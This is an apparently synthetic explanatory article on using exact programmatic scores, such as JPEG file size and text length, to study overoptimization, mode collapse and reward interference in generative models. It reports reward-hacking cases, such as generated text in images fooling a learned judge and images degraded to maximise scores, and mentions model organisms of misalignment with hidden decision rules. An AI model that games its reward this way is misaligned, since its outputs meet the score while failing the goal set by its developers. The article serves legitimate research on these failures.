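# Programmatic non-human objectives as testbeds for optimization pressure

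## What a programmatic objective is and why researchers optimize one

A programmatic objective is a score that a fixed program computes from a generative model's output, without human judgement or a learned model. Examples include the size of an image file in kilobytes and the number of words in a text. Researchers train models on these scores to see what else changes in a model when training strongly optimizes a single quantity. The scores are exact and take little compute, which makes them useful for this research even though hardly anyone wants an image generator or a chatbot that pushes them to their limits.

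The standard example is JPEG file size. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that turns a written description into a picture, to produce pictures whose JPEG files are as small as possible. JPEG is a common format for photographs that uses fewer bytes for smooth areas than for fine texture. The description given to the model, called the prompt, was the name of one of 398 animals. The number that training tries to raise is called the reward. Black (2023), a plain-language account of the same work also titled *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, gives the reward as the negative of the file size in kilobytes, so a 40 kB picture of a dog scores −40, which is better than the −90 of a 90 kB picture. Every picture was 512 by 512 pixels, so only its content could change the file size.

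A text-to-image model learns from pictures and their captions, and captions rarely include file size, so asking for a small file in the prompt doesn't work. Black and colleagues chose file size as an objective partly for that reason.

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise in steps. During original training, developers add random noise to real pictures and the network learns to estimate the cleaner version. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt, the step number and the current picture to estimate a slightly cleaner one, and the software draws the next picture at random from a bell curve centered on that estimate. Black and colleagues used 50 steps. The random draws let one prompt produce many different pictures. They also make the probability of each step easy to calculate exactly, unlike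 that of the finished picture.

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning uses those step probabilities. In each round the model drew 256 pictures, a program saved them as JPEGs and read off the sizes, and an update to the network made the steps behind the better pictures more likely. In symbols, with $c$ the prompt, $x_0$ the finished picture, $x_t$ the picture with $t$ steps still to go and $\theta$ the network's parameters, the direction of the simplest such update is

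$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

The reward $r$ arrives only once, at the end, and multiplies every step that led there. Black and colleagues first rescaled the rewards separately for each prompt, so that images of dogs are compared only with other images of dogs, and images of zebras are not penalized for their stripes. The formula does not require the slope of the reward, which matters because JPEG compression, as *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) points out, is a discrete operation with no usable slope.

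The trained model dropped backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. Researchers measure such changes against the reference model, which is the model before optimization. Optimization pressure is how far a procedure moves the outputs toward high scores. It is usually measured as KL divergence from the reference model, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another. Many training procedures subtract a penalty for this divergence. Black and colleagues instead inspected the saved versions of each model by hand and kept the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate.

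### Three failures

*Overoptimization* occurs when further optimization raises the rewarded score while something the experimenter values gets worse. For example, if a call centre pays its staff per finished call, calls will be short, but customers will call again the next day. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), one search algorithm reduced JPEG file size by producing nonsensical pictures that ignored the prompt.

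*Mode collapse* is the loss of distinct kinds of output that the reference model could produce and that still score well. Training for small files ought to remove shaggy dogs on gravel, which compress badly, so their loss doesn't count. An example of mode collapse is a trained model that draws only one of nine smooth-coated breeds when all nine compress equally well.

*Reward interference* means that training on two objectives together gives a worse result on one of them than training on that objective alone. A courier who earns bonuses for speed and for saving fuel will probably deliver more slowly than one who earns a bonus only for speed.

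*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more narrowly, as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward, the score used in training, strictly lowers the true reward. The JPEG experiment has no built-in true reward. Its score measures file size accurately, so any problem must appear in something the score leaves out, and the experimenter has to specify what that is.

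### How a learned reward differs

No program can compute whether an answer is helpful or a picture attractive, so developers collect human judgements and train a network, called the reward model, to predict them. Black and colleagues also tested this approach, replacing file size with an existing aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings of images.

More often the data are comparisons. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the picks into scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each output $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

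$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_i - r_j, \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If three people in four prefer A to B, the gap between them is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The formula also implies that if A beats B three to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C nine to one. Real people may not behave like that, and the textbook calls the formula a useful approximation.

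To fit the scores, a developer takes a pretrained network, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the whole to minimize the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all the comparisons. Suppose the network already scores the chosen output 1 point above the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 and the correction is mild. If it has the pair the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31 and the push on the score gap is about 2.7 times as strong. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A reward-model score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a file of 60 kB is 60 kB on any computer.

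*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tested four widely used models that predict which images people prefer. On a standard set of human choices, the models picked the same image as the person 62% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Part of the shortfall is presumably due to disagreement among people. Counting has a right answer, though, and the same four models distinguished a correct count from a wrong one in 53% to 63% of cases on one benchmark and 63% to 87% on another. The paper also compared the newest model, HPSv3, with the general vision-language network it started from. Training on preferences raised its agreement with people by 10 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the first counting benchmark by about 8 points.

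Optimization finds weaknesses in learned judges. In one experiment, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to judge whether pictures matched prompts that asked for a given number of animals. Training produced pictures with writing in them, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA scored them highly because of the text. Text in a picture can't cause this kind of error when the objective is file size, because a program measures a 60 kB file as 60 kB whatever the picture shows.

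Not all programs are safe rewards. Unit tests for code and answer checkers for mathematics are programs, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a checker that looks only at the final answer leaves room for guessing and fabricated reasoning. The paper calls a reward misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A unit test can fail in this way because it is a proxy for correct code. File size in the JPEG experiment is not a proxy for anything, which makes it useful as an instrument but also makes its relevance doubtful.

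### The comparison with model organisms

Biologists have long faced a version of this problem. A model organism is a species that they study for what it may show about other species. The US National Institutes of Health's 2000 list included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and budding yeast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Model Organisms* (2026) follows the philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli in asking which phenomena a model organism represents and how many other species the results extend to. The philosophers of science Levy and Currie hold that inferences from model organisms are empirical extrapolations, which often rest on shared ancestry. A finding about a mouse gene is evidence about people partly because mice and people inherited the gene from a common ancestor.

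The term "model organism" reached AI safety with *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed deliberately building models with a dangerous tendency, such as behaving well in training and differently in deployment, to study its causes and test remedies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likens the practice to giving mice a disease to test a treatment. The post grades such models by realism, from those that only prove a behaviour is possible to those that give evidence of how likely it is when developers are trying to avoid it. One early commenter who liked the proposal still doubted that the less realistic versions would provide much evidence about what happens outside experiments.

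The way a researcher builds the organism can also change the result. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a different training method to rebuild 80 published language models, each with a hidden decision rule trained into it. The published versions kept 86% of the base model's score on a chat benchmark but only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Rebuilding recovered much of the loss. Where general ability improved most, one common tool for reading a model's internal states also became better at recovering the hidden rule, so how well the tool appeared to work depended partly on the training method.

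A file-size experiment differs from these in that the researcher installs the reward and observes which failure follows, if any, instead of installing the failure. Its closest biological analogue may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Krogh organism, after the physiologist August Krogh. This is an animal that scientists choose because one feature is unusually easy to study, like the squid with its very large nerve fibre. Findings from such animals usually do not generalize broadly, and generalizing from artificial systems is harder still because they share no ancestry with anything. Experimenters can instead appeal to shared machinery, since the same model and training algorithm work equally well with file size and a learned preference score. Whether that is enough has to be argued for each finding.

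### Three experimental designs

In the simplest design, the experimenter trains a model on the programmatic objective alone and checks for damage by recording off-target measures during training. These track qualities that nobody rewards, such as variety or fidelity to the prompt. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses the negative of the squared pixel error between a picture and its JPEG copy as its reward, so pictures that change little under compression score highest. It compares training methods on three learned preference scores, a diversity score and several other measures. It makes the comparison at roughly equal reward, because otherwise a method that barely changed the model would look harmless. This design misses any damage that nobody thought to measure. The results also need careful interpretation. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with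 Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) observes that reduced detail and smoother regions can explain smaller JPEG files, and warns against mistaking those changes for better or more varied pictures. Arguably, though, a plain background isn't damage if the objective rewards it.

A different use of the program is as the gold objective, the score that the experiment treats as the truth, while the model trains on a learned imitation of it. The pattern comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed reward model play the part of the human judges and label the data, trained proxy reward models on those labels, optimized the proxies, and followed both scores as the gold one rose and then fell. Their gold standard was itself a network. With a program in its place the procedure becomes very concrete:

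1. Draw pairs of pictures from the reference model.
2. Label the one with the smaller file as the winner.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the labels.
4. Optimize the image generator against that reward model.
5. Measure the real file sizes of what comes out.

The labels contain no human inconsistency, so any gap between the proxy and the real size comes from the learning and the optimization. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which builds a testbed of this kind for language models, requires that the proxy and the true reward be able to diverge and that the true reward be easy to compute exactly. Ordinary mathematics problems don't meet the first requirement, because matching the reference answer is nearly the same as solving the problem. Realistic agent tasks tend not to meet the second, because judging whether the agent did the job takes a lot of work.

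In the remaining design, the program supplies one of several rewards. This design is the closest to everyday practice, since developers of language models often add rewards for length and format to the reward for a correct answer. According to *GDPO* (2026), the usual approach is to sum the rewards and train on the total with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each output against others drawn for the same prompt. In one such run, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps. To show that the other rewards caused the fall, an experimenter also needs a run on correctness alone, with the same model, prompts and number of steps, because performance can also deteriorate when training on a single reward. The way the rewards are combined could also be the cause. *CorrGRPO* (2026) finds that dividing the summed reward by its spread, as GRPO does, lets the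 components with the largest spread dominate the adjustment for how the rewards vary together.

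## Choosing an objective and checking that it is exact

For pictures, the usual programmatic objectives are JPEG file size, brightness and the number of objects shown. For text, they are length in characters or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), the number of words, and whether the output passes a format check. A program can compute some of these exactly, but others require a learned model. The experimenter needs to know which ones are exact before training starts, because an error in the score can look like a failure of optimization.

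### The candidates

In the table, $b$ is the file size in bytes, $n$ is a measured length, $n^*$ is the target length, $k$ is the number of objects requested in the prompt, and $\hat{k}$ is the number a detector finds.

| Objective | Score | Range | Ties | Smooth | Depends on the prompt | Within reach of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG file size | $-b/1000$ | below 0; a blank picture sets the limit | rare | no | no | partly, by asking for plain pictures |
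| Brightness | average over pixels of $0.2126R+0.7152G+0.0722B$ | 0 to 1 | rare | yes | no | partly, by asking for snow or white walls |
| Characters or tokens | $-\lvert n-n^*\rvert$ | 0 or below | some | no | only if the target does | mostly |
| Words | $-\lvert n-n^*\rvert$ | 0 or below | more | no | only if the target does | mostly |
| Format check | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail | 0 or 1 | nearly all | no | only if the format does | usually |
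| Object count | $-\lvert\hat{k}-k\rvert$ | 0 or below | many | no | yes | partly; models miscount |

*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) uses the brightness formula as the reward for a search that picks favourable random noise while a picture forms, without any training. The formula's weights roughly follow the eye's sensitivity, so a pure green picture scores 0.72 and a pure blue one 0.07. A blank white picture gets the highest possible score. On a model that makes 64-by-64-pixel pictures, the search raised average brightness from 0.50 to 0.98, which leaves almost nothing to optimize. On Stable Diffusion, average brightness rose from 0.48 to 0.71.

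A score is smooth if a small change to the output changes the score by a small, predictable amount, so that a training method can follow the slope. Brightness has the same slope everywhere, while file size has no usable slope. Reinforcement learning works without a slope, but slowly. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) maximized a learned aesthetic score by following its slope, more than 200 times faster than with the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues. A speedup that large is a strong incentive to replace file size with a smooth score.

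Ties matter because a model trained with GRPO learns only from differences in score among outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a model already passes a format check 95% of the time, and each prompt gets a group of 16 outputs. In 44% of the groups ($0.95^{16}$), every output passes, so the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. At a pass rate of 99%, this happens in 85% of the groups. Ties are just as common when the model nearly always fails. Black and colleagues had prompts of that kind, such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model never got right. They think training on such a prompt alone would hardly have improved the results, and they credit the improvement to learning carried over from other prompts.

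Captions rarely state file size, so a direct request for a 40 kB image fails. An indirect request may still bring the file closer to that size, since a picture of a dog on a plain white background should compress better than one of a dog in a meadow. By contrast, requests for short answers or a given format are common in the training text of language models.

An objective that can be reached by prompting can still be useful, because the prompted model makes a good control. If prompted and trained short answers are equally vague, shortness is probably the cause, but if only the trained ones are vague, the likely cause is training. Clark and colleagues included a similar control for the aesthetic score by searching for the prompt wording that scored best without training.

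Each score in the table evaluates one output at a time, so none of them can reward variety. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a score that can. It compares outputs in pairs and penalizes similarity, so it depends on the whole distribution and is not an average of separate scores. An experimenter using an ordinary programmatic objective therefore has to record variety as an off-target measure.

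### Counting characters and counting objects

A program can count the characters in a text without error once someone has decided what a character is. The word "naïve" has five characters if the file stores the ï as one symbol and six if it stores the i and the dots separately. Counting words also requires a rule. If the program splits the text at spaces, "the cat sat on the mat" has six words and "the-cat-sat-on-the-mat" has one, so training for few words could produce a lot of hyphens. The count would still be correct under the program's rule, but the experimenter can read the rule, find the loophole and close it.

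A program can't directly count objects, such as turtles, in a generated picture, because the file contains only pixels. A learned model has to find the objects first. This can be an object detector or a vision-language model, which takes a picture and answers in words. A score that relies on either model is no longer purely programmatic, even if everything after the detection step is simple arithmetic.

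The turtle pictures that fooled LLaVA are the best-known example. Black and colleagues used a two-step reward in which LLaVA described each picture and BERTScore, which also relies on a neural network, compared the description with the prompt. The image model could therefore score well by writing something like the prompt into the picture. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas", evidently a garbled "six turtles".

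Researchers call it a typographic attack when written words in a picture override what the picture shows. Nobody planned the attack here; pictures with number-like writing happened to score better, and training made them more common. The reward calculation used two neural networks and included no explicit count, so nothing guaranteed that a picture of eight turtles would be scored as showing eight.

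Writing in an image is less likely to mislead an object detector, but a detector-based reward may not be a count either. Clark and colleagues used a detector called OWL-ViT to add strawberries to pictures of fruit bowls. One version of their reward added up the detector's confidence scores, so three doubtful strawberries at 0.5 each scored higher than one obvious strawberry at 0.95. This worked for their goal of adding more strawberries, but it wouldn't work for a prompt that asks for exactly three.

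### What happened with GenEval and text recognition

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on two rewards of this mixed kind. The first is GenEval, a benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of two trains", which uses an object detector to check the images. The second uses a text-recognition model to read the writing in an image, and a program then compares it with the words in the prompt. The paper compares Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with its own method, GDRO, which trains on 16 images per prompt generated in advance.

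Both methods raised both scores. For the text task, the team then asked 21 people to pick the best picture in each of 20 sets for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality. Each set had one picture from the original model and three from trained models.

| Model | Text-recognition score | Votes for best match to prompt | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 before training | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
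| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained models | | 13.8% | 7.1% |

On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie between the three trained models. People mostly saw no difference between scores of 0.87 and 0.95, although they did notice that the pictures had become worse. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A GDRO picture had the right words at a slant, and the text-recognition model scored it 0.50. Flow-GRPO produced large, upright letters that scored 1.0 but crowded out much of the scene. So some of the later gain probably came from making text that was already legible to people easier for the model to recognize.

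Marking down correct but slanted text is a measurement error that a better text reader would fix. The loss of scenery is an omission that even a perfect text reader wouldn't fix, because the score never included scenery. A score based on file size can have omissions but not measurement errors.

The vote is small and covers only the text task. For GenEval, the evidence comes from another learned judge, UnifiedReward, which rates pictures from 1 to 5. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.89, while the style rating fell from 3.24 to 3.09 and coherence from 3.62 to 3.51. The rating for match to the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45, even though the pictures had become almost flat drawings. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so a picture can lose nearly all its detail and still match. An off-target measure that depends on the same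 short prompts can therefore fail to detect this loss.

They also propose a corrected score, $r(\hat{u}-3)+0.2$, where $r$ is the original reward and $\hat{u}$ is the average UnifiedReward rating. (For GenEval, they leave the prompt-match rating out of the average.) On the text task, Flow-GRPO's corrected score fell from 0.55 after 160 steps to 0.48 after 400, while the original reward kept rising. The direction of this change agrees with the human votes, but its size depends heavily on the formula. Subtracting 3 turns a fall in the average rating from 3.40 to 3.29 into a 26% cut in the multiplier, and the paper says that the corrected score can't measure the degree of reward hacking precisely.

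### Settings that change the objective

Even an exact score depends on settings that papers often leave out. Black and colleagues give the resolution of their pictures but not the quality setting of the JPEG encoder, a number up to 100 that controls how much detail the encoder throws away. ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.jpeg_compressibility* (2026), which adapts code that Black released, sets it to 95. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how much this matters by saving one synthetic picture at several settings:

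| Quality setting | 10 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 2,113 | 4,307 | 8,074 | 20,156 | 40,473 |

The JPEG quality setting can also change which of two pictures has the smaller file. A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to fine checks. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, rounds to a whole number and compresses the results. Lower quality means larger steps. A faint grain of strength 4 rounds to zero with a step of 10 and takes up almost no space, but with a step of 1 the encoder stores it. At quality 10, a picture with faint grain all over can therefore have a smaller file than one with a few hard edges, while at quality 95 its file can be larger.

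Resolution also matters, because every JPEG file contains several hundred bytes of headers and tables, whatever the picture shows. On very small pictures that overhead is a large share of the file, and the model can't remove it. In *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, the average file before optimization was 1.3 kB at 32 by 32 pixels and 31 kB at 256 by 256. The larger pictures have 64 times as many pixels but only 24 times as many bytes, partly because of this overhead. The smallest average that any method in the paper reached at 32 by 32 was 0.86 kB, and that method severely degraded the pictures.

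A rescaling or a cap may look harmless. The ByteDance code measures the file in kilobytes and divides by −500, so a 60 kB picture scores −0.12. GRPO divides by the spread within each group, and the 500 cancels. It doesn't cancel if the experimenter subtracts a KL penalty from the raw score. With $D$ for the divergence and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty,

$$-\frac{60}{500}-\beta D=\frac{1}{500}\big(-60-500\,\beta D\big),$$

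so the same $\beta$ holds the model back 500 times as strongly as it would with the score in plain kilobytes.

Ramesh and Mardani wanted a compressibility score between 0 and 1. They took 3,000 bytes as the upper limit after looking at 50 compressed photographs, and their paper prints the formula as

$$1-\frac{3000-b}{b}.$$

The printed formula equals −1 at 1,000 bytes and 1 at 3,000 bytes, so it rises with file size and would reward pictures that compress badly. The intended formula is probably $1-b/3000$, which gives 0.67 and 0 at those sizes. The error may exist only in print, and testing two values is enough to catch it. The corrected formula still requires a decision about files over 3,000 bytes, which score below zero. If the program sets all negative scores to zero, those files tie, and the model gets no credit for shrinking one until it is under 3,000 bytes.

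A detector's count also depends on a confidence threshold. Suppose a prompt asks for three dogs and the detector reports four possible dogs with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The count is two at a threshold of 0.8, three at 0.5 and four at 0.3. Only the 0.5 threshold gives full marks, and training with it would not penalize any number of extra half-hidden dogs as long as the confidence for each stayed below 0.5.

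### File size or reconstruction error

Several papers use the word "compressibility" for something other than file size. Clark and colleagues cite Black's experiment as their inspiration, but they needed a smooth score. They rebuilt JPEG in software that can compute slopes, compressed each picture $x_0$ with a function $c$, decompressed it with a function $d$, and used the reward

$$r(x_0)=-\lVert x_0-d(c(x_0))\rVert^2 .$$

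This score measures how much a picture changes when the encoder compresses it, and it doesn't include the number of bytes. The paper also reports a fixed compression ratio of four to one. If the ratio is literally fixed, every picture of a given resolution produces a file of the same size, so file size couldn't affect the score.

File size and reconstruction error can rank pictures in opposite orders. For example, if one pattern in a block has a strength of 40 and the step size is 10, the encoder stores a 4 and the decoder restores exactly 40. The error is zero, but the pattern takes up space in the file. If the strength is 4, the encoder stores a zero, which makes the file smaller but gives a squared error of 16. The faint pattern therefore scores better on file size and worse on reconstruction error. In the extreme case, a picture of pure static that had already been saved as a JPEG would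 change very little when opened and saved again at the same setting, so it would score well on reconstruction error despite its enormous file.

In practice, the two rewards seem to push models in a similar direction. The pictures in Clark and colleagues have plain backgrounds and soft subjects, much like those Black's file-size reward produced. Smooth pictures score well on both rewards, and smoothing is presumably easier for a model to learn than matching its patterns to an encoder's step sizes. It is less clear whether this holds under much stronger optimization.

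*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses another measure. It converts the picture to greyscale, cuts it into 8-by-8 blocks as JPEG does, and measures the 43 finest of the 64 patterns in each block. Each pattern with strength $d$ adds $\sigma(\kappa(|d|-\tau))$ to a soft count. This term is close to 1 when the strength is well above the threshold $\tau$ and close to 0 when it is well below, and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the change is. A lower count gives a higher reward. The score is smooth and follows the logic of JPEG more closely than reconstruction error does, but it leaves out colour detail and the 21 coarser patterns, which also take up bytes in a real file.

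Scores from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when both papers call the objective "JPEG compressibility". Comparisons within one paper can still be sound. The matched comparison in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, where reconstruction errors at quality 75 are within 4% of each other, fairly tests which method keeps more detail of the subject, but it doesn't show which method makes the smallest files. Finding that out would require saving every method's pictures with the same encoder at the same setting and counting the bytes.

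### A checklist for choosing

1. Does any learned model stand between the output and the score? If so, treat the score as a proxy.
2. Does the written description fix every setting, including units, resolution, caps and thresholds?
3. Does the program put a few handmade examples in the right order?
4. Do outputs from the reference model differ in score, and is there room to improve?
5. How far does prompting alone get?
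6. What is the silliest output with a perfect score, and which off-target measure would expose it?

JPEG file size for pictures of animals is an example of an objective that involves no learned model. The description might specify 512 by 512 pixels, quality 95, a named version of the encoder, and a score equal to minus the file size in units of 1,000 bytes. Among handmade examples, a grey square should score best, a photograph of a dog on a lawn second, and random static worst. A few hundred pictures from the reference model will show the spread of scores for each prompt. Ties should be rare, and files can get much smaller than usual, since a blank picture takes up only a few kilobytes. For the prompting control, the experimenter adds "on a plain white background" to the prompt and measures file size again. A single flat colour would get a perfect score with no animal in the picture, so the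 experiment also needs a measure of whether the animal is still there. That measure will probably involve a learned model, which is more acceptable for a quantity that training doesn't optimize.

For text, the objective can be an answer of 400 characters, scored without a learned model as $-\lvert n-400\rvert$, where $n$ is the character count. The description has to say how the program counts accented letters, and the program should remove trailing spaces before counting, or the model could reach 400 by padding. The handmade examples also show that an empty answer and an 800-character answer both score −400, so an experimenter who thinks the empty answer is worse needs a different formula.

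The cap on output length should be well above the usual length of the reference model's answers. If those answers usually run to 1,500 characters and the software stops the model after 300 tokens, or very roughly 1,200 characters of English, most answers will score around −800 and the differences between them will largely disappear. Prompting will probably get close to the target, so the prompted model is a necessary control. The experimenter also has to record whether the answers are correct, because 400 copies of the letter "a" would score a perfect 0.

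## Measuring how hard the objective is being optimized

Before comparing two runs that optimize JPEG file size, an experimenter has to choose a measure of how strongly each run optimized it. The options are the number of training steps, the number of reward queries (outputs that the program scores), n in best-of-n sampling, the weight of the KL penalty, and the KL divergence from the reference model, but any of these can be misleading.

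Training steps are the easiest measure to record and the least informative. The learning rate and batch size affect how far each step moves the model, so 400 steps may move it much further in one paper than in another. Steps within a single run aren't equal either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the second half of a run added about three quarters of the total.

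The number of reward queries measures how much scoring a method used, but not what it did with the scores, since a program can score 25,600 pictures without changing the model. Best-of-n sampling draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Its n is easier to interpret because the method has no learning rate to tune, but n isn't defined for methods that train the model.

The penalty weight depends on the units of the score, as the factor of 500 in the ByteDance code showed. The weight determines how far the model moves only if training runs long enough for reward and penalty to balance. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence and sometimes use no explicit penalty. A weakly penalized run that stops early can therefore end closer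 to the reference model than a long, strongly penalized run.

KL divergence measures the movement itself. For one prompt, with $p$ the trained model's distribution over outputs and $p_0$ the reference model's,

$$D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a filter keeps only the best-scoring fraction $w$ of the reference model's outputs, each output it keeps becomes $1/w$ times as likely, so the KL is $\log(1/w)$. Keeping the best half gives 0.69 nats, the best tenth gives 2.3, and the best hundredth gives 4.6.

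KL measures how far a model has moved, but not in which direction. A model that switches from generating images of dogs on lawns to dogs on beaches has moved a long way, perhaps without making any file smaller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this problem and its reverse, in which a small, well-aimed change adds little KL but alters behaviour substantially.

### Exponential tilting

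A KL figure is more useful if the experimenter knows the highest average score that any model could reach at that KL. Exponential tilting provides this. Let $r$ be the score and $\beta>0$ the penalty weight. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The tilted distribution reweights each of the reference model's outputs by the exponential of its score:

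$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Solving for the score gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$. The second is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p=p^*$. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers and applies it to diffusion models.

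Tilting also gives the highest average score possible at a fixed KL. Let $K=D(p^*\|p_0)$. By the same equation, any model with a KL of $K$ or less has an average score of at most $\beta\log Z+\beta K$, and the tilted distribution reaches exactly that. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this result to draw a frontier of the highest possible score at each KL. The frontier applies to every method, including best-of-n, which has no penalty term.

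Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score, which matters for tests of mode collapse. When two scores differ, the ratio of the outputs' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference. If the score is minus the file size and $\beta$ is 7.5 kB, each 7.5 kB saved multiplies an output's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. Tilting therefore multiplies the probability of a 70 kB picture relative to a 100 kB one by $e^4$, or about 55.

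### The limit for Gaussian scores

Suppose the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (In the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma$ stood for a different thing, the logistic function.) For a bell curve, $\beta\log Z=\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The equation above then gives, for any model at a KL of $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mu\;\le\;\beta K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

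This is true for every positive $\beta$, so it is true for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{2K}/2$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The tilted distribution reaches this limit. Tilting a bell curve shifts its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses nearly the same proof and shows that, with a learned reward, the amount of preference data sets a second limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the first limit to every score whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and stresses that a better algorithm can't exceed it.

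If the reference model's pictures have an average file size of 100 kB and a standard deviation of 15 kB, the largest possible reduction in the average at $K=2$ is $15\times\sqrt{4}=30$ kB, so tilting brings the average down to 70 kB. About 2% of the reference model's pictures are 70 kB or smaller, compared with half of the tilted model's.

Because of the square root, each further 15 kB reduction requires more KL than the last. A total reduction of 15 kB takes 0.5 nats, 30 kB takes 2 and 45 kB takes 4.5. If a paper reports a 45 kB reduction at a KL of 2 nats for these pictures, either the scores don't follow a bell curve or the KL figure is wrong.

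### Best-of-n and ties

Best-of-n has a formula of its own. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. The ranks of ordinary outputs are spread evenly. The best of $n$ draws has rank density $nu^{n-1}$, so its KL divergence from the reference model is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, the KL divergence $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 saves about 26.5 kB per picture. The largest average saving possible at 1.84 nats is 28.7 kB.

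| n | KL in nats | Average saving | Largest possible saving at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 8.5 kB | 9.3 kB |
| 4 | 0.64 | 15.4 kB | 16.9 kB |
| 16 | 1.84 | 26.5 kB | 28.7 kB |
| 100 | 3.62 | 37.6 kB | 40.3 kB |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 48.6 kB | 51.6 kB |

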